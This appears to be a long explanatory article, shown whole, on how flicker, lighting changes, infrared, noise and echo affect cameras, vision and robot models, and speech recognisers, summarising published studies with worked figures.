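A camera may also miss a lamp's pulses for many frames in a row. If it takes exactly 30 frames a second, each frame begins exactly three lamp cycles after the last, so the camera would catch every pulse or miss every pulse until small timing errors changed how the frames and pulses lined up. This could be dangerous at a traffic light. *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a page from the self-driving technology company TIER IV, explains that a camera cannot capture the colour of a signal that emits no light during the exposure.

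Exposures of 10 milliseconds or more would always catch some of this lamp's light. Cameras use longer exposures in dim conditions, so the lamp might disappear from the picture in bright sun and reappear under cloud, and few users would suspect that the bright light made it disappear.

A camera can avoid most of the flicker from lamps that pulse with the mains supply if its exposure lasts a whole number of pulses. Many cameras have a setting for the local mains frequency, but it is easy to get wrong. The front camera in Cowling's experiment in Denmark was set for 60 hertz, although the local supply runs at 50. Cowling still advises against correcting such a mistake between recording the training data and using the robot, because the correction would change the images.

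### Rolling shutters

Most phone cameras expose and read a picture row by row, an arrangement called a rolling shutter. Under a pulsing lamp, some rows collect more light than others, so the picture shows bright and dark bands that nobody in the room can see. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to read all the rows and the lamp pulses 100 times a second, the picture will have two bright bands and two dark ones. These bands often move between frames, so a dark one may cover a person's eyes in one frame and their chin in the next.

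*RIFLE* (2025) describes the same effect in photographs of phone screens and LED displays, which also pulse too fast for people to see. The stripes depend on the camera's settings as well as the light source. *VDFP* (2026), a paper on removing them from video, notes that shorter exposures usually make them more pronounced. Cameras shorten the exposure on brighter days, which can strengthen the stripes from an indoor lamp unless the daylight is much brighter than the lamp's light.

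### Infrared light and deliberate interference

The silicon in camera sensors responds to near-infrared light, though colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks most of it. In low light, many security cameras move this filter aside and switch on an infrared lamp, which gives them a black-and-white picture in a room that looks dark to people. Materials can also look different in infrared. If two jackets look equally black to the eye, one may appear dark grey and the other almost white, depending on the fabric and dye.

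A camera with automatic mode switching changes from colour to infrared when the light falls below a certain level. Near that level, a slight dimming at dusk can trigger the switch, so the face model receives a very different kind of image even though the hallway looks hardly darker to the resident than it did a minute earlier.

Security researchers have used rolling shutters and infrared light to mislead cameras without people nearby noticing. A related experiment, *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), tested pulsed light on cameras that merge several exposures into one picture. On one recent phone, half of the frames were severely darker than under continuous light. The pulses made a battery-powered security camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials. These results cover only the cameras' response, and a bystander might well have noticed the light. The pulses also disturbed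 a simpler camera that does not merge exposures, though the most extreme darkening occurred in cameras that do.

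## How vision models turn small image changes into different decisions

A small change in a picture can change a vision model's decision when the model's score is already close to the threshold. A score far from the threshold can also cross it if the model has learned to depend on something the light alters, such as an exact shade of colour.

### How a score crosses the threshold

Suppose the door camera's threshold is 0.5. The resident scores 0.53 on Monday and her name appears, but on Tuesday, in slightly greyer light, she scores 0.48 and the alert reads "Person".

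How many visits end differently depends on how many scores lie just above the threshold. Let $t$ be the threshold and suppose that the greyer light lowers every score by a small amount $\delta$. The alert changes for the visits that would have scored between $t$ and $t + \delta$. If $p(t)$ is the density of scores near the threshold, their share of all visits is

$$\text{share that flips} \approx p(t) \times \delta.$$

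If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their density would be 1 everywhere. With a density of 0.6 near the threshold and a shift of 0.05, 3% of visits (0.6 × 0.05) get a different alert. A model whose scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1 has few scores near the threshold. At a density of 0.1, the same shift would change the alert for only 0.5% of visits.

Real changes in light raise some scores and lower others. If half of the scores rise by 0.05 and half fall by 0.05, the camera starts naming someone in about 1.5% of visits and stops naming someone in another 1.5%. It names people as often as before, but its response has changed for about 3% of visits. A test for hidden sensitivity therefore has to compare the results for each visit before and after the change in light.

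The score comes from a long series of weighted sums over the pixels. One such sum might cover 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by 1% of full brightness in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.001. If every pixel changes in the direction that raises the sum, it moves by 0.1, a hundred times as much. Sensor noise is close to the random case. A lamp brightens or colours whole regions at once, so its effects are more likely to add up. But if the weights in a sum add up to zero, brightening every pixel equally has no effect on it.

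Many models then convert the final sum, $z$, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The curve is steepest in the middle. Lowering $z$ by 0.2 reduces a score of 0.53 to 0.48, but a score of 0.98 only to about 0.976. With a threshold of 0.5, a small change is more likely to alter the decision in borderline cases, because their scores are close to the threshold and also move the most.

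### Nearly identical video frames

An early large test of small image changes used ordinary video. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Four trained reviewers compared the frames in pairs and threw out about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because something had visibly moved or blurred or the label was wrong. This left 3,139 sets, typically of about 20 similar frames each.

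The researchers first scored 45 classifiers on the central frames, then on the frame in each set that gave the worst result. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and by 10 on the other. Three object detectors, which also have to locate the object, lost a median of 14 points on a standard measure of detection quality.

These figures come from a strict measure, under which a classifier fails a set if it gets any of the 20 or so frames wrong. A classifier that erred independently on 1% of frames would fail about 18% of the sets. An earlier study with a more lenient measure had found a loss of only about 3%. The strict measure suits a doorbell that sends an alert based on a single frame. A system that averages its scores over a second of video would do better than these figures.

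The frames differed in small movements and compression as well as light, and the classifiers belong to an earlier generation. Still, the results show that human reviewers can compare two pictures side by side, judge them alike, and miss a difference that changes a model's answer. More accurate classifiers also did better on the worst frames, but even one of the strongest fell from 84.8% accuracy to 70.2% on them.

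### Cues that change with the light

Training adjusts a model until it gives the right answers on the training pictures, whichever features it uses to do so. If a red ball always appears under the same lamp in those pictures, its exact shade identifies it as reliably as its round outline does, and nothing in the training favours the outline. A different lamp changes the shade but not the outline, so a model that relies on the shade may no longer recognise the ball.

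Vision models often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Adults go by the shape about 96% of the time, and most models only 20% to 40%. Texture consists of fine contrasts, which noise hides in dim light and a low lamp exaggerates. A model that relies on texture is therefore probably more sensitive to changes in light than one that relies on shape, though these pictures don't test that directly.

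A robot model can come to depend on colour even when its task does not require it. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, one of the vision-language-action models that Cowling used, on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for robot arms. When they removed the colour from the camera images, the model's success rate fell from 81.2% to zero on one set, from 89.4% to 10.0% on another and from 58.4% to zero on the third.

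The tasks could be done without colour. A copy of the model trained on randomly recoloured images scored 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% in greyscale, close to its results in colour. The ordinary copy had evidently learned to use colour where shape and position would have been enough. Its scores in greyscale may also have collapsed partly because it had never been trained on grey images.

### Flashing lights and reflective clothing

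Emergency lights and reflective clothing make vehicles and people easier for drivers to see, but can make them harder for a camera system to detect.

For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) fitted a white car with red and blue flashing lights and filmed it through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They ran four openly available object detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence that the video showed a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights came on, it fluctuated, dropping below 0.4 in three of the four. In one pair of frames, a detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. On the curve described above, that fall takes a change in $z$ about 37 times as large as the borderline fall from 0.53 to 0.48.

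In another recording, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rate. One detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a demanding threshold of 0.9 when the flashers were blue, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames when they were red and blue. Darkness made the problem worse, with the lowest confidence falling from 0.95 in full daylight to 0.59 in the dark over a series of ten recordings.

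With a lower threshold, the system would detect the car in more frames, but it would also react to more things that aren't cars. Feldman and colleagues tried three programs that track objects from frame to frame, but none bridged the gaps in detection. The researchers saw similar swings in video from all seven driver-assistance cameras in the study and from a phone.

Feldman and colleagues undertook the study because of 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit emergency vehicles. The study can't explain those crashes, because they note that they had no access to Tesla's own detector, and driver distraction is already known to have been a primary cause. But it shows how a driver could be misled. A flashing police car is easy for people to see at night, so a driver might well assume that the car's camera detects it even better than usual.

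Reflective clothing poses the same problem for pedestrians. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 kilometres an hour in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints, which help drivers recognise pedestrians by highlighting the movement of their limbs. Street lighting at the crosswalk was off, at 10 lux or at 20 lux.

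The Honda CR-V never slowed for the jacket or the strips, whatever the street lighting. With low beams it also failed to slow for black clothing on the unlit road, but it slowed for black and white clothing once the street lights were on. The Mazda CX-5 never slowed for the strips. On the unlit road it slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing, cutting its speed by 53% compared with 30%, but at 20 lux of street lighting it slowed less for the jacket, by 62% compared with 84%. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips at 10 lux.

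Across all combinations of clothing and lighting, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Each combination had at most three trials per car, and Kidd and Spivey ran no statistical tests, so small differences mean little, but a consistent failure to brake is harder to dismiss. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may detect strips on dark clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person, and that standard test mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances.

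IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling it "untenable" that safety clothing may make people harder for automatic braking systems to recognise. It also says that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, so they are still worth having. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects at night, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

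### Who bears the errors

The person harmed by an error is sometimes not the user. A pedestrian who puts on a reflective jacket can't know which make of car is coming, and the car's owner may never learn that the jacket affects how the car responds. Errors can also harm some groups of people more than others.

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues looked for such differences in commercial systems from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and in three academic models. Face detection means finding where a face is in a picture. It comes before recognition, so a door camera that fails to find the resident's face cannot compare it with its saved faces.

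Researchers used software to degrade each of 66,662 photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur and altered brightness, at five strengths. They compared each face detection system's output on the degraded picture with its output on the original. This measures how easily a change in picture quality changes the system's output, whether or not the system found the face correctly in the original.

One of the four photo collections had labels for skin type and lighting quality. In that collection, all six systems were less stable when the person had darker skin, and five of the six were less stable when the person was dimly lit. The differences were modest. In the paper's charts, the odds of a better result were up to roughly a tenth higher for lighter skin and up to roughly a fifth higher for good light. Across all the collections, the systems were also least stable on photos of the oldest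 people. They were usually less stable on photos of people annotators perceived as masculine, which surprised the researchers because earlier audits of face recognition had found a bias against women.

In dim light, the disparity between skin types disappeared. Most of the systems were less stable overall in dim light, so the disparity most likely disappeared because people with lighter skin lost their advantage. A company that tested its product only in dim rooms could miss the disparity, so tests need to vary both lighting and skin type.

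The companies have probably changed their systems since 2022. The image degradation came from software, so the study shows who is more exposed to poor image quality in general. Only the lighting labels describe real light.

### How much lighting matters to robots

In published tests, changes in lighting barely affect some robot-arm models and make others fail almost completely. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. They altered the light by changing its colour and direction, the brightness of reflections and whether objects cast shadows. The most robust model's success rate fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. The success rate of the least robust, an older model called OpenVLA, fell by 72 points to 4.4%.

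Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, argue that changes in the background or environment hardly affect the results of their robot tests. They run ten real robot arms on which researchers can test models over the internet, and they let the room's lighting vary from day to day. Their evidence is their own experience and a small demonstration in which they altered the images from one moment of a typical run and found that the models' planned movements stayed largely the same.

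That is weak evidence about lighting, because a plan that survives an edited picture may still fail over a whole task. Small errors in movement build up, and each one changes what the camera records next. Yakefu and colleagues also say that a measured success rate can swing from 0% to 100% between tests with the same model, task and objects. They attribute much of this to how people set out the objects. With so much variation from other causes, a substantial effect of lighting could go unnoticed.

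Watanabe and colleagues found the largest effects when they added a spotlight to the simulated LIBERO scenes, choosing its colour, brightness, height and beam width at random for each attempt. SmolVLA's success on one set of tasks fell from 81.2% to 15.4%. They then used a program to search 300 settings for the most damaging spotlight, which reduced success to zero. On the other two sets of tasks, success was 7.8% and 22.4% under random spotlights and zero under the worst one. In the most extreme case, the simulated arm strayed 115.5 centimetres from its normal path, which could be dangerous near a person.

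The studies disagree partly because they changed the light in different ways. Cowling dimmed a whole room, and the cameras' automatic exposure could compensate for most of the change. But automatic exposure and white balance each apply one correction to the whole picture. If a red spotlight falls on half of a table, a correction that suits the lit half makes the other half look wrong. Watanabe and colleagues left both automatic settings on when they repeated their test with a real robot arm, and a spotlight still cut SmolVLA's success at putting a ball in a bin from 67.5% to zero in 40 attempts.

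Camera position also matters. Fei and colleagues tested a model called OpenVLA-OFT with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. Changed light lowered its success rate by 11 points with the wrist camera and 27 without it. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A wrist camera records an object's edges from a few centimetres away, and these change less than the look of the whole scene. Robots with wrist cameras can still fail when the light changes, as the real arm did under the spotlight.

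Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement. OpenVLA did very badly in both simulated studies. On the set of tasks where SmolVLA fell from 81.2%, OpenVLA fell from 84.0% to 1.6% under the worst spotlight. The models that held up better in *LIBERO-Plus* mostly have a wrist camera or were trained on more varied data. SmolVLA's image-processing part was trained on a wide range of pictures, but the part that controls the arm was trained from scratch on simulated scenes with constant light.

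The figures also measure different things. A search for the worst spotlight shows that a disastrous setting exists, which matters if someone might set up such a light on purpose, but it doesn't show how often a home would have one. Tests with random spotlights come closer to measuring an average effect, but they include strong colours and narrow beams that few living rooms contain. Anyone in the room would also see these spotlights, so they are hidden only in the sense that the user may not know a coloured lamp can stop the robot from working.

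A patch of afternoon sun on a kitchen table is an intermediate case between Cowling's dimmed room and the spotlights. Automatic exposure cannot fully correct it because it covers only part of the scene, but its colour is much weaker than that of most of the random spotlights. Its effect on a robot is therefore likely to be between negligible and severe, depending heavily on the model and the cameras.

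Lighting also rarely changes alone. Fei and colleagues tested one model on pairs of changes, such as new lighting and a shifted camera, and it did worse than expected from the effect of each change alone. A robot that can handle either evening light or a slightly knocked camera may not handle both at once.

### Training with altered colours

Data augmentation, which Afifi and Brown used against white-balance errors, is also the most common remedy for changes in lighting. It varies a property of the training images at random, so that property no longer helps predict the answer and the model learns to ignore it. This protects the model when a lamp changes the same property in use, but it removes information that some tasks need.

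Watanabe and colleagues measured both effects. They first trained SmolVLA with a broad augmentation that varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness and could change any hue to any other, so a red ball might look green or blue. This appeared to solve the problem in simulation. On the tasks where random spotlights had cut success to 15.4%, the new model succeeded 79.4% of the time in normal light, 77.4% under random spotlights and 78.8% under the worst spotlight. It also did equally well in greyscale, which suggests it had stopped using colour.

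Hardly any of the simulated tasks required the model to tell objects apart by colour alone, so the researchers added a task on the real arm in which the instruction named either a red ball or a blue ball, with both on the table. They also tested a narrower augmentation, ChromaGuard, which makes the same changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves hue unchanged. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates on the real arm, with each one-ball rate based on 40 attempts and each two-ball rate on 80.

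| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Red or blue ball, normal light | Red or blue ball, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Broad augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue-preserving augmentation | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With broad augmentation, the model succeeded 48.8% of the time, about as often as a robot that picked up one of the two balls at random and never dropped it. About 90% of its failures involved the wrong ball. Without augmentation, it succeeded 78.8% of the time, and only about 12% of its failures involved the wrong ball. Developers could easily miss this decline because the simulated scores looked excellent and performance on the one-ball task improved.

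Preserving hue removed this drawback for SmolVLA, which reached 95.0% success in normal light and never took the wrong ball there. The second model, π0.5, benefited much less. On the two-ball task in normal light, it scored 47.5% without augmentation, 40.0% with the broad version and 51.3% with the hue-preserving version, all near chance. Most of the failures involved the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's earlier training left it poor at telling colours apart. The hue-preserving version raised its success under the spotlight from 18.8% to 55.0%, but the evidence that this kind of augmentation protects the use of colour comes only from SmolVLA.

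In a harder test, SmolVLA had to choose between a red ball and a pink one. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which the hue-preserving augmentation varies. With augmentation, the model succeeded in 82.5% of attempts in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% without it. All the augmented model's failures under the spotlight involved the wrong ball, so it still sometimes confused similar colours.

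The strength of the alterations matters too. With a milder version, close to the training software's default settings, SmolVLA reached 82.5% on the red-and-blue task in normal light but only 45.0% under the spotlight. Developers therefore have to decide which properties matter for the robot's tasks and vary the others widely. A robot that sorts laundry needs to distinguish colours, while one that stacks identical boxes may not, and a general household robot will do both kinds of task.

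Augmentation also does little against changes unlike those used in training. Shankar and colleagues tested classifiers trained on images with added noise, blur, altered contrast or compression. On one of their two collections, the accuracy of these classifiers fell by 15.6 percentage points between similar video frames, compared with 15.0 for ordinary classifiers. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied conditions. Its success rate across all seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Under changed light, the rate rose only from 92.7% to 94.9%, because it was already high.

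### Shape and contrast instead of colour

Lu and colleagues imitated the development of human vision by training a model on heavily degraded pictures and gradually improving them. Newborn babies see blurred images with little contrast or colour, and their vision sharpens over years. An ordinary model classified pictures by shape 34% of the time and got 63.0% of normal pictures right. One version of the new training raised the use of shape to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised the use of shape to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

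The new models also performed better on degraded images. Most of the shift toward relying on shape came from the gradual increase in contrast, and the shift was weaker when the researchers showed the same degraded pictures in random order. These tests used edited pictures, so the benefit under real changes in lighting is still a prediction.

Another approach removes some of the effect of lighting before the picture reaches the model. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, replace each pixel's value with its difference from its surroundings, much as cells in the human retina do. If $y$ is the picture and $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(d)}$ are increasingly blurred copies of it, the model receives

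$$z = y - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} y^{(i)}.$$

Adding the same brightness to every pixel raises the picture and its blurred copies equally, so $z$ stays the same. This happens because the weights used to compute $z$ add up to zero. Halving the light halves every pixel and therefore $z$, so edges get fainter but stay where they were.

The researchers trained models only on daytime street scenes to label each pixel as road, car, person and so on, then tested them at night. The models that received contrasts did about as well as ordinary ones by day and better in the dark. However, the method discards absolute brightness, so a device that had to judge whether a room was dark enough to need a lamp would have to get that information some other way.

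## How microphones and speech models respond to noise, echo and silence

A microphone in a kitchen records a voice, a fan and the echoes of both as one signal. People pick out the voice so easily that they may not notice how much noise surrounds it. A speech model works only with the signal the microphone and the device's software pass on. Its output can change when the fan runs a little faster, when the user steps back from the device or even when nobody is speaking.

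### From the microphone to the transcript

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which the device measures repeatedly. Speech recognisers often use 16,000 measurements a second, enough to capture frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The device may be closer to a noise than its user is. If a smart speaker stands beside an extractor fan, its microphone picks up much more of the fan than someone at the kitchen table hears, so that person can't tell how noisy the recording is.

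Automatic gain makes quiet signals louder and loud ones quieter. Like gain in a camera, it amplifies the noise along with the signal, so it doesn't separate a voice from a fan. Noise suppression then tries to remove sounds that aren't speech. If the device sends the sound elsewhere, as in a phone call, compression reduces the data by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to miss. A traditional phone line carries little above 3,400 hertz. This removes much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f", though callers rarely notice until someone has to spell a name.

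Most speech recognisers work from *spectral features*, which software calculates from the pressure measurements. It cuts the sound into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, measures the energy of each slice in a set of frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each value. The results form a kind of picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other.

Because each value is the logarithm of the energy in a frequency band, turning up the volume adds the same amount to every value and leaves the pattern unchanged. Noise changes the pattern, especially in the quiet parts. Suppose a vowel has 1,000 units of energy in one band and a soft consonant has 1 unit in another, a difference of 30 decibels. If a fan adds 10 units to each band, the energies become 1,010 and 11, and the difference shrinks to just under 20 decibels. The vowel has hardly changed, but the fan now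 supplies most of the energy in the consonant's band.

The model turns these features into words. Whisper, a free speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, predicts its transcript piece by piece from the sound and the text so far. It can therefore use context to fill in an unclear word, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. A voice assistant then uses a rule to turn the transcript into an action, such as starting a timer.

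### Noise, echo and word errors in numbers

Engineers give the signal-to-noise ratio of speech in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right),$$

where $P_{\text{signal}}$ and $P_{\text{noise}}$ are the power of the voice and of the noise. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and at −5 decibels the noise has about three times the power of the voice. The ratio falls by 2 decibels when the noise power rises by 58%, or when the voice gets weaker by the equivalent amount. A voice reaches the microphone with about 6 decibels less strength each time the distance doubles. If the fan stays the same and the resident moves from 2 metres away to 2.5, the ratio falls by about 1.9 decibels.

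Echo is commonly measured by the reverberation time, the time that sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops. A standard approximation is

$$T_{60} \approx \frac{0.161\,V}{A},$$

where $V$ is the room's volume in cubic metres and $A$ is its total sound absorption, expressed as an equivalent area of perfectly absorbing surface in square metres. A 40-cubic-metre kitchen with 16 square metres of absorption has a reverberation time of 0.40 seconds. If the resident takes away a rug and curtains that contributed 4 of those square metres, the time rises to 0.54 seconds. A fifth of a second after a vowel, roughly the length of a syllable, its echo has then faded by only 22 decibels instead of 30, so it covers more of the next sound.

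Echo also interferes more when a speaker is farther from the microphone, because the direct sound weakens with distance while the echoes stay about equally strong throughout the room. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a collection of echoing speech for testing recognisers, confirms that errors fall as the direct sound gets stronger relative to the echoes.

The usual measure of those errors is the word error rate:

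$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$ counts the words that the recogniser replaced with others, $D$ the words it left out, $I$ the words it added and $N$ the words that the person said. Take the seven-word command "turn off the kitchen light at ten". A transcript that begins "turn on" contains one replaced word, which gives an error rate of 14%. A correct transcript with "please" at the end has one added word and the same 14%. The first transcript reverses the command and the second is harmless, so the word error rate doesn't measure how much an error matters.

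The measured error rate also depends on how the scorer treats spelling and fillers such as "um". In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems, every system's error rate for English in quiet conditions fell by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points when the scorer wrote all numbers as digits and ignored fillers.

*RIR-Mega-Speech* reports an error rate of 7.7% for speech with echo alone. Setting a subset of 500 recordings to a common loudness resulted in a rate of 8.0%, a difference well within chance. Adding white noise 10 to 15 decibels below the voice to the same subset then raised the rate to 31.0%. Automatic gain, which evens out loudness, is therefore unlikely to cause many errors by itself, but a hiss much quieter than the voice can.

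### The effect of two decibels

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) gives word error rates for two recognisers on clearly read audiobooks with added music and noise.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Parakeet | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

Both curves are steepest between 0 and −5 decibels. For Canary, the slope there is

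$$\frac{19.38 - 5.08}{5} \approx 2.9 \text{ percentage points per decibel},$$

and for Parakeet it is about 1.5. If Canary's error rate rises in a straight line, a loss of 2 decibels takes it from 5.1% to 10.8%, or from about 5 wrong words in a hundred to 11. The curve is getting steeper, so the first 2 decibels probably cost less than the last 2. If the error rate instead grows by the same factor with each decibel, it rises from 5.1% to 8.7% over the first 2 decibels and from 11.3% to 19.4% over the last 2.

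For a voice assistant, getting a whole command right matters more than getting each word right. If each word has an independent 5.1% chance of being misheard, the assistant gets a six-word command entirely right 73% of the time. After the loss of 2 decibels, that falls to between 50% and 58%, depending on the shape of the curve. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sentences, so the actual fall is probably smaller.

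A user would probably not notice a 2-decibel change, since listeners in McShefferty and colleagues' experiment needed a difference of 3 decibels. How strongly a speech model reacts to the change depends on how close it already is to making errors, as with scores near a decision threshold. In a quiet room, the change has almost no effect. Canary's error rate rises by only 0.28 points between 25 and 10 decibels, or about 0.04 points for every 2 decibels.

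A speech recogniser's error rate can start to climb steeply well before the noise is as loud as the voice when the noise is other people talking. *Oído* (2026) describes a recogniser that runs on a five-dollar chip. When the voice was 5 decibels louder than the noise, car noise raised the error rate by less than 0.3 points, kitchen or living-room noise by roughly 1 to 2 points, and cafeteria noise by 4.7 to 6.0 points. With four people talking in the background, the error rate in one set of results rose from 8.4% to 25.9% as the difference fell from 10 decibels to 5, or 3.5 points per decibel. In every other set, it rose by at least 15 points over the same range.

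Car noise is mostly low rumble, while background talk occupies the same frequencies as the user's voice and contains real words. A user who judges noise by its loudness may worry about the dishwasher but not about a quiet conversation in the next room.

Small models, and models with little training in a language, make more errors in noise. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) trained the smallest version of Whisper on clean recordings of Javanese. Its error rate was 60% in quiet, 101% at 0 decibels and 149% at −10 decibels. (The rate can exceed 100% because words the recogniser adds count as errors.) Training on noisy recordings lowered the rate at −10 decibels to 109% but raised it in quiet to 65%. Larger versions of Whisper lost less accuracy in noise.

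### Current systems with a distant microphone

Benchmarks such as *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) compare many recognisers under the same difficult conditions. Some of the most recent results for commercial systems come from *Beyond Word Error Rate*, which used audiobook sentences that researchers had played in a room and recorded with a distant microphone. With several people talking in the background, the systems' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words.

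Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 recordings with background talk. These counted as empty transcripts. On the other 33 recordings, its error rate was 40.3%, close to that of the best system, so most of its poor score came from returning nothing, which a user would experience as a device that sometimes doesn't respond.

A speech recogniser that works well in one room may also work poorly in another. Zoom's recogniser made the fewest errors when people were talking or a television was playing, but was worse than average with a distant microphone in a quiet room. Someone who chose a product after trying it in silence might therefore pick one of the weaker ones for a family living room.

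### How people and recognisers compare

*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, in pub noise and in steady noise with the frequency range of speech, at several levels. According to Aldholmi's *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (2026), the large version of Whisper beat the listeners in most of these conditions and equalled them in the pub noise.

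People and speech models made different kinds of errors, however. According to the University of Zurich, people who missed part of a sentence often wrote down only a fragment. In the hardest conditions, Wav2vec 2.0 frequently produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences, filling the gaps with completely wrong information. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) also found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners when people spoke a second language, but that its answers diverged from theirs, especially in stronger noise.

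When noise causes Whisper to write a fluent but wrong sentence, users have less reason to suspect a problem than if it had written a fragment, which would show that something was missing. They also can't predict the mistakes by asking themselves which words would be hard to hear.

Aldholmi's own experiment used 40 Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners were 20 people with normal sight and hearing, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss who had taken off their hearing aids. They could all replay each sentence as often as they liked. When the speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise, Whisper got more than 90% of the words right, about as many as the sighted listeners with normal hearing. When the speech was 10 decibels quieter than the noise, Whisper got 55% right, compared with 60% for those listeners, 85% for the blind listeners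 and 25% for those with hearing loss.

If the result for blind listeners holds up, it matters for devices that help people with poor sight. A blind user may easily follow a conversation in a noisy station and have no reason to think that her phone cannot follow it.

The groups were small, and some of the figures conflict. Whisper's overall error rate at −10 decibels is 45%, but its rates for commands and questions are 25% and 20%, and an average can't exceed both of its parts. The ordering of the groups is more credible than the exact percentages.

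*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports a much wider gap between people and machines. People still understood 80% of the key words when noise was as loud as speech, while a modern recogniser got more than 80% of words wrong in heavy noise. That recogniser did far worse than Canary and Parakeet in the table above. The tasks were designed to be hard for machines, and the human results came from nine volunteers and earlier studies, so the gap may reflect those tasks more than ordinary use.

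### Noise suppression can raise errors

People usually prefer recordings with less noise. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing noise first also helps speech recognisers. They did the study for EkaCare, an Indian health company whose product writes notes from medical consultations. They took 500 recordings of mock consultations and added hospital background noise, short sounds such as beeps and slamming doors, or a steady hiss, each at three strengths. Four recognisers then transcribed every recording with and without noise suppression.

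The suppression program, MetricGAN+, divides the sound into time slices and frequency bands, as a recogniser does. A trained model estimates how much of the sound in each band of each slice is speech, and the program turns down the rest. Its developers trained the model to improve scores that predict how good speech sounds to people.

Noise suppression made the transcripts worse in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. It raised the word error rate, adjusted so that "5mg" and "five milligrams" count as the same, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. With hospital noise at 10 decibels, suppression raised Whisper's rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. With the strongest hiss, it raised the rate for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 from 11.2% to 57.8%. Even without added noise, it raised the four recognisers' error rates by between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

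Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that modern recognisers have learned from many noisy recordings and may cope with noise by themselves, so suppression mainly removes useful detail. The second is that suppression may also add distortions that people don't notice but that are unlike anything in the recogniser's training data. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*. They split the errors that suppression leaves in a recording into leftover noise and *artifacts*, which are sounds created by the processing, and found that artifacts particularly harmed recognition. Mixing some of the original recording back in may therefore help, because it makes the artifacts weaker relative to the speech, although it also adds some noise.

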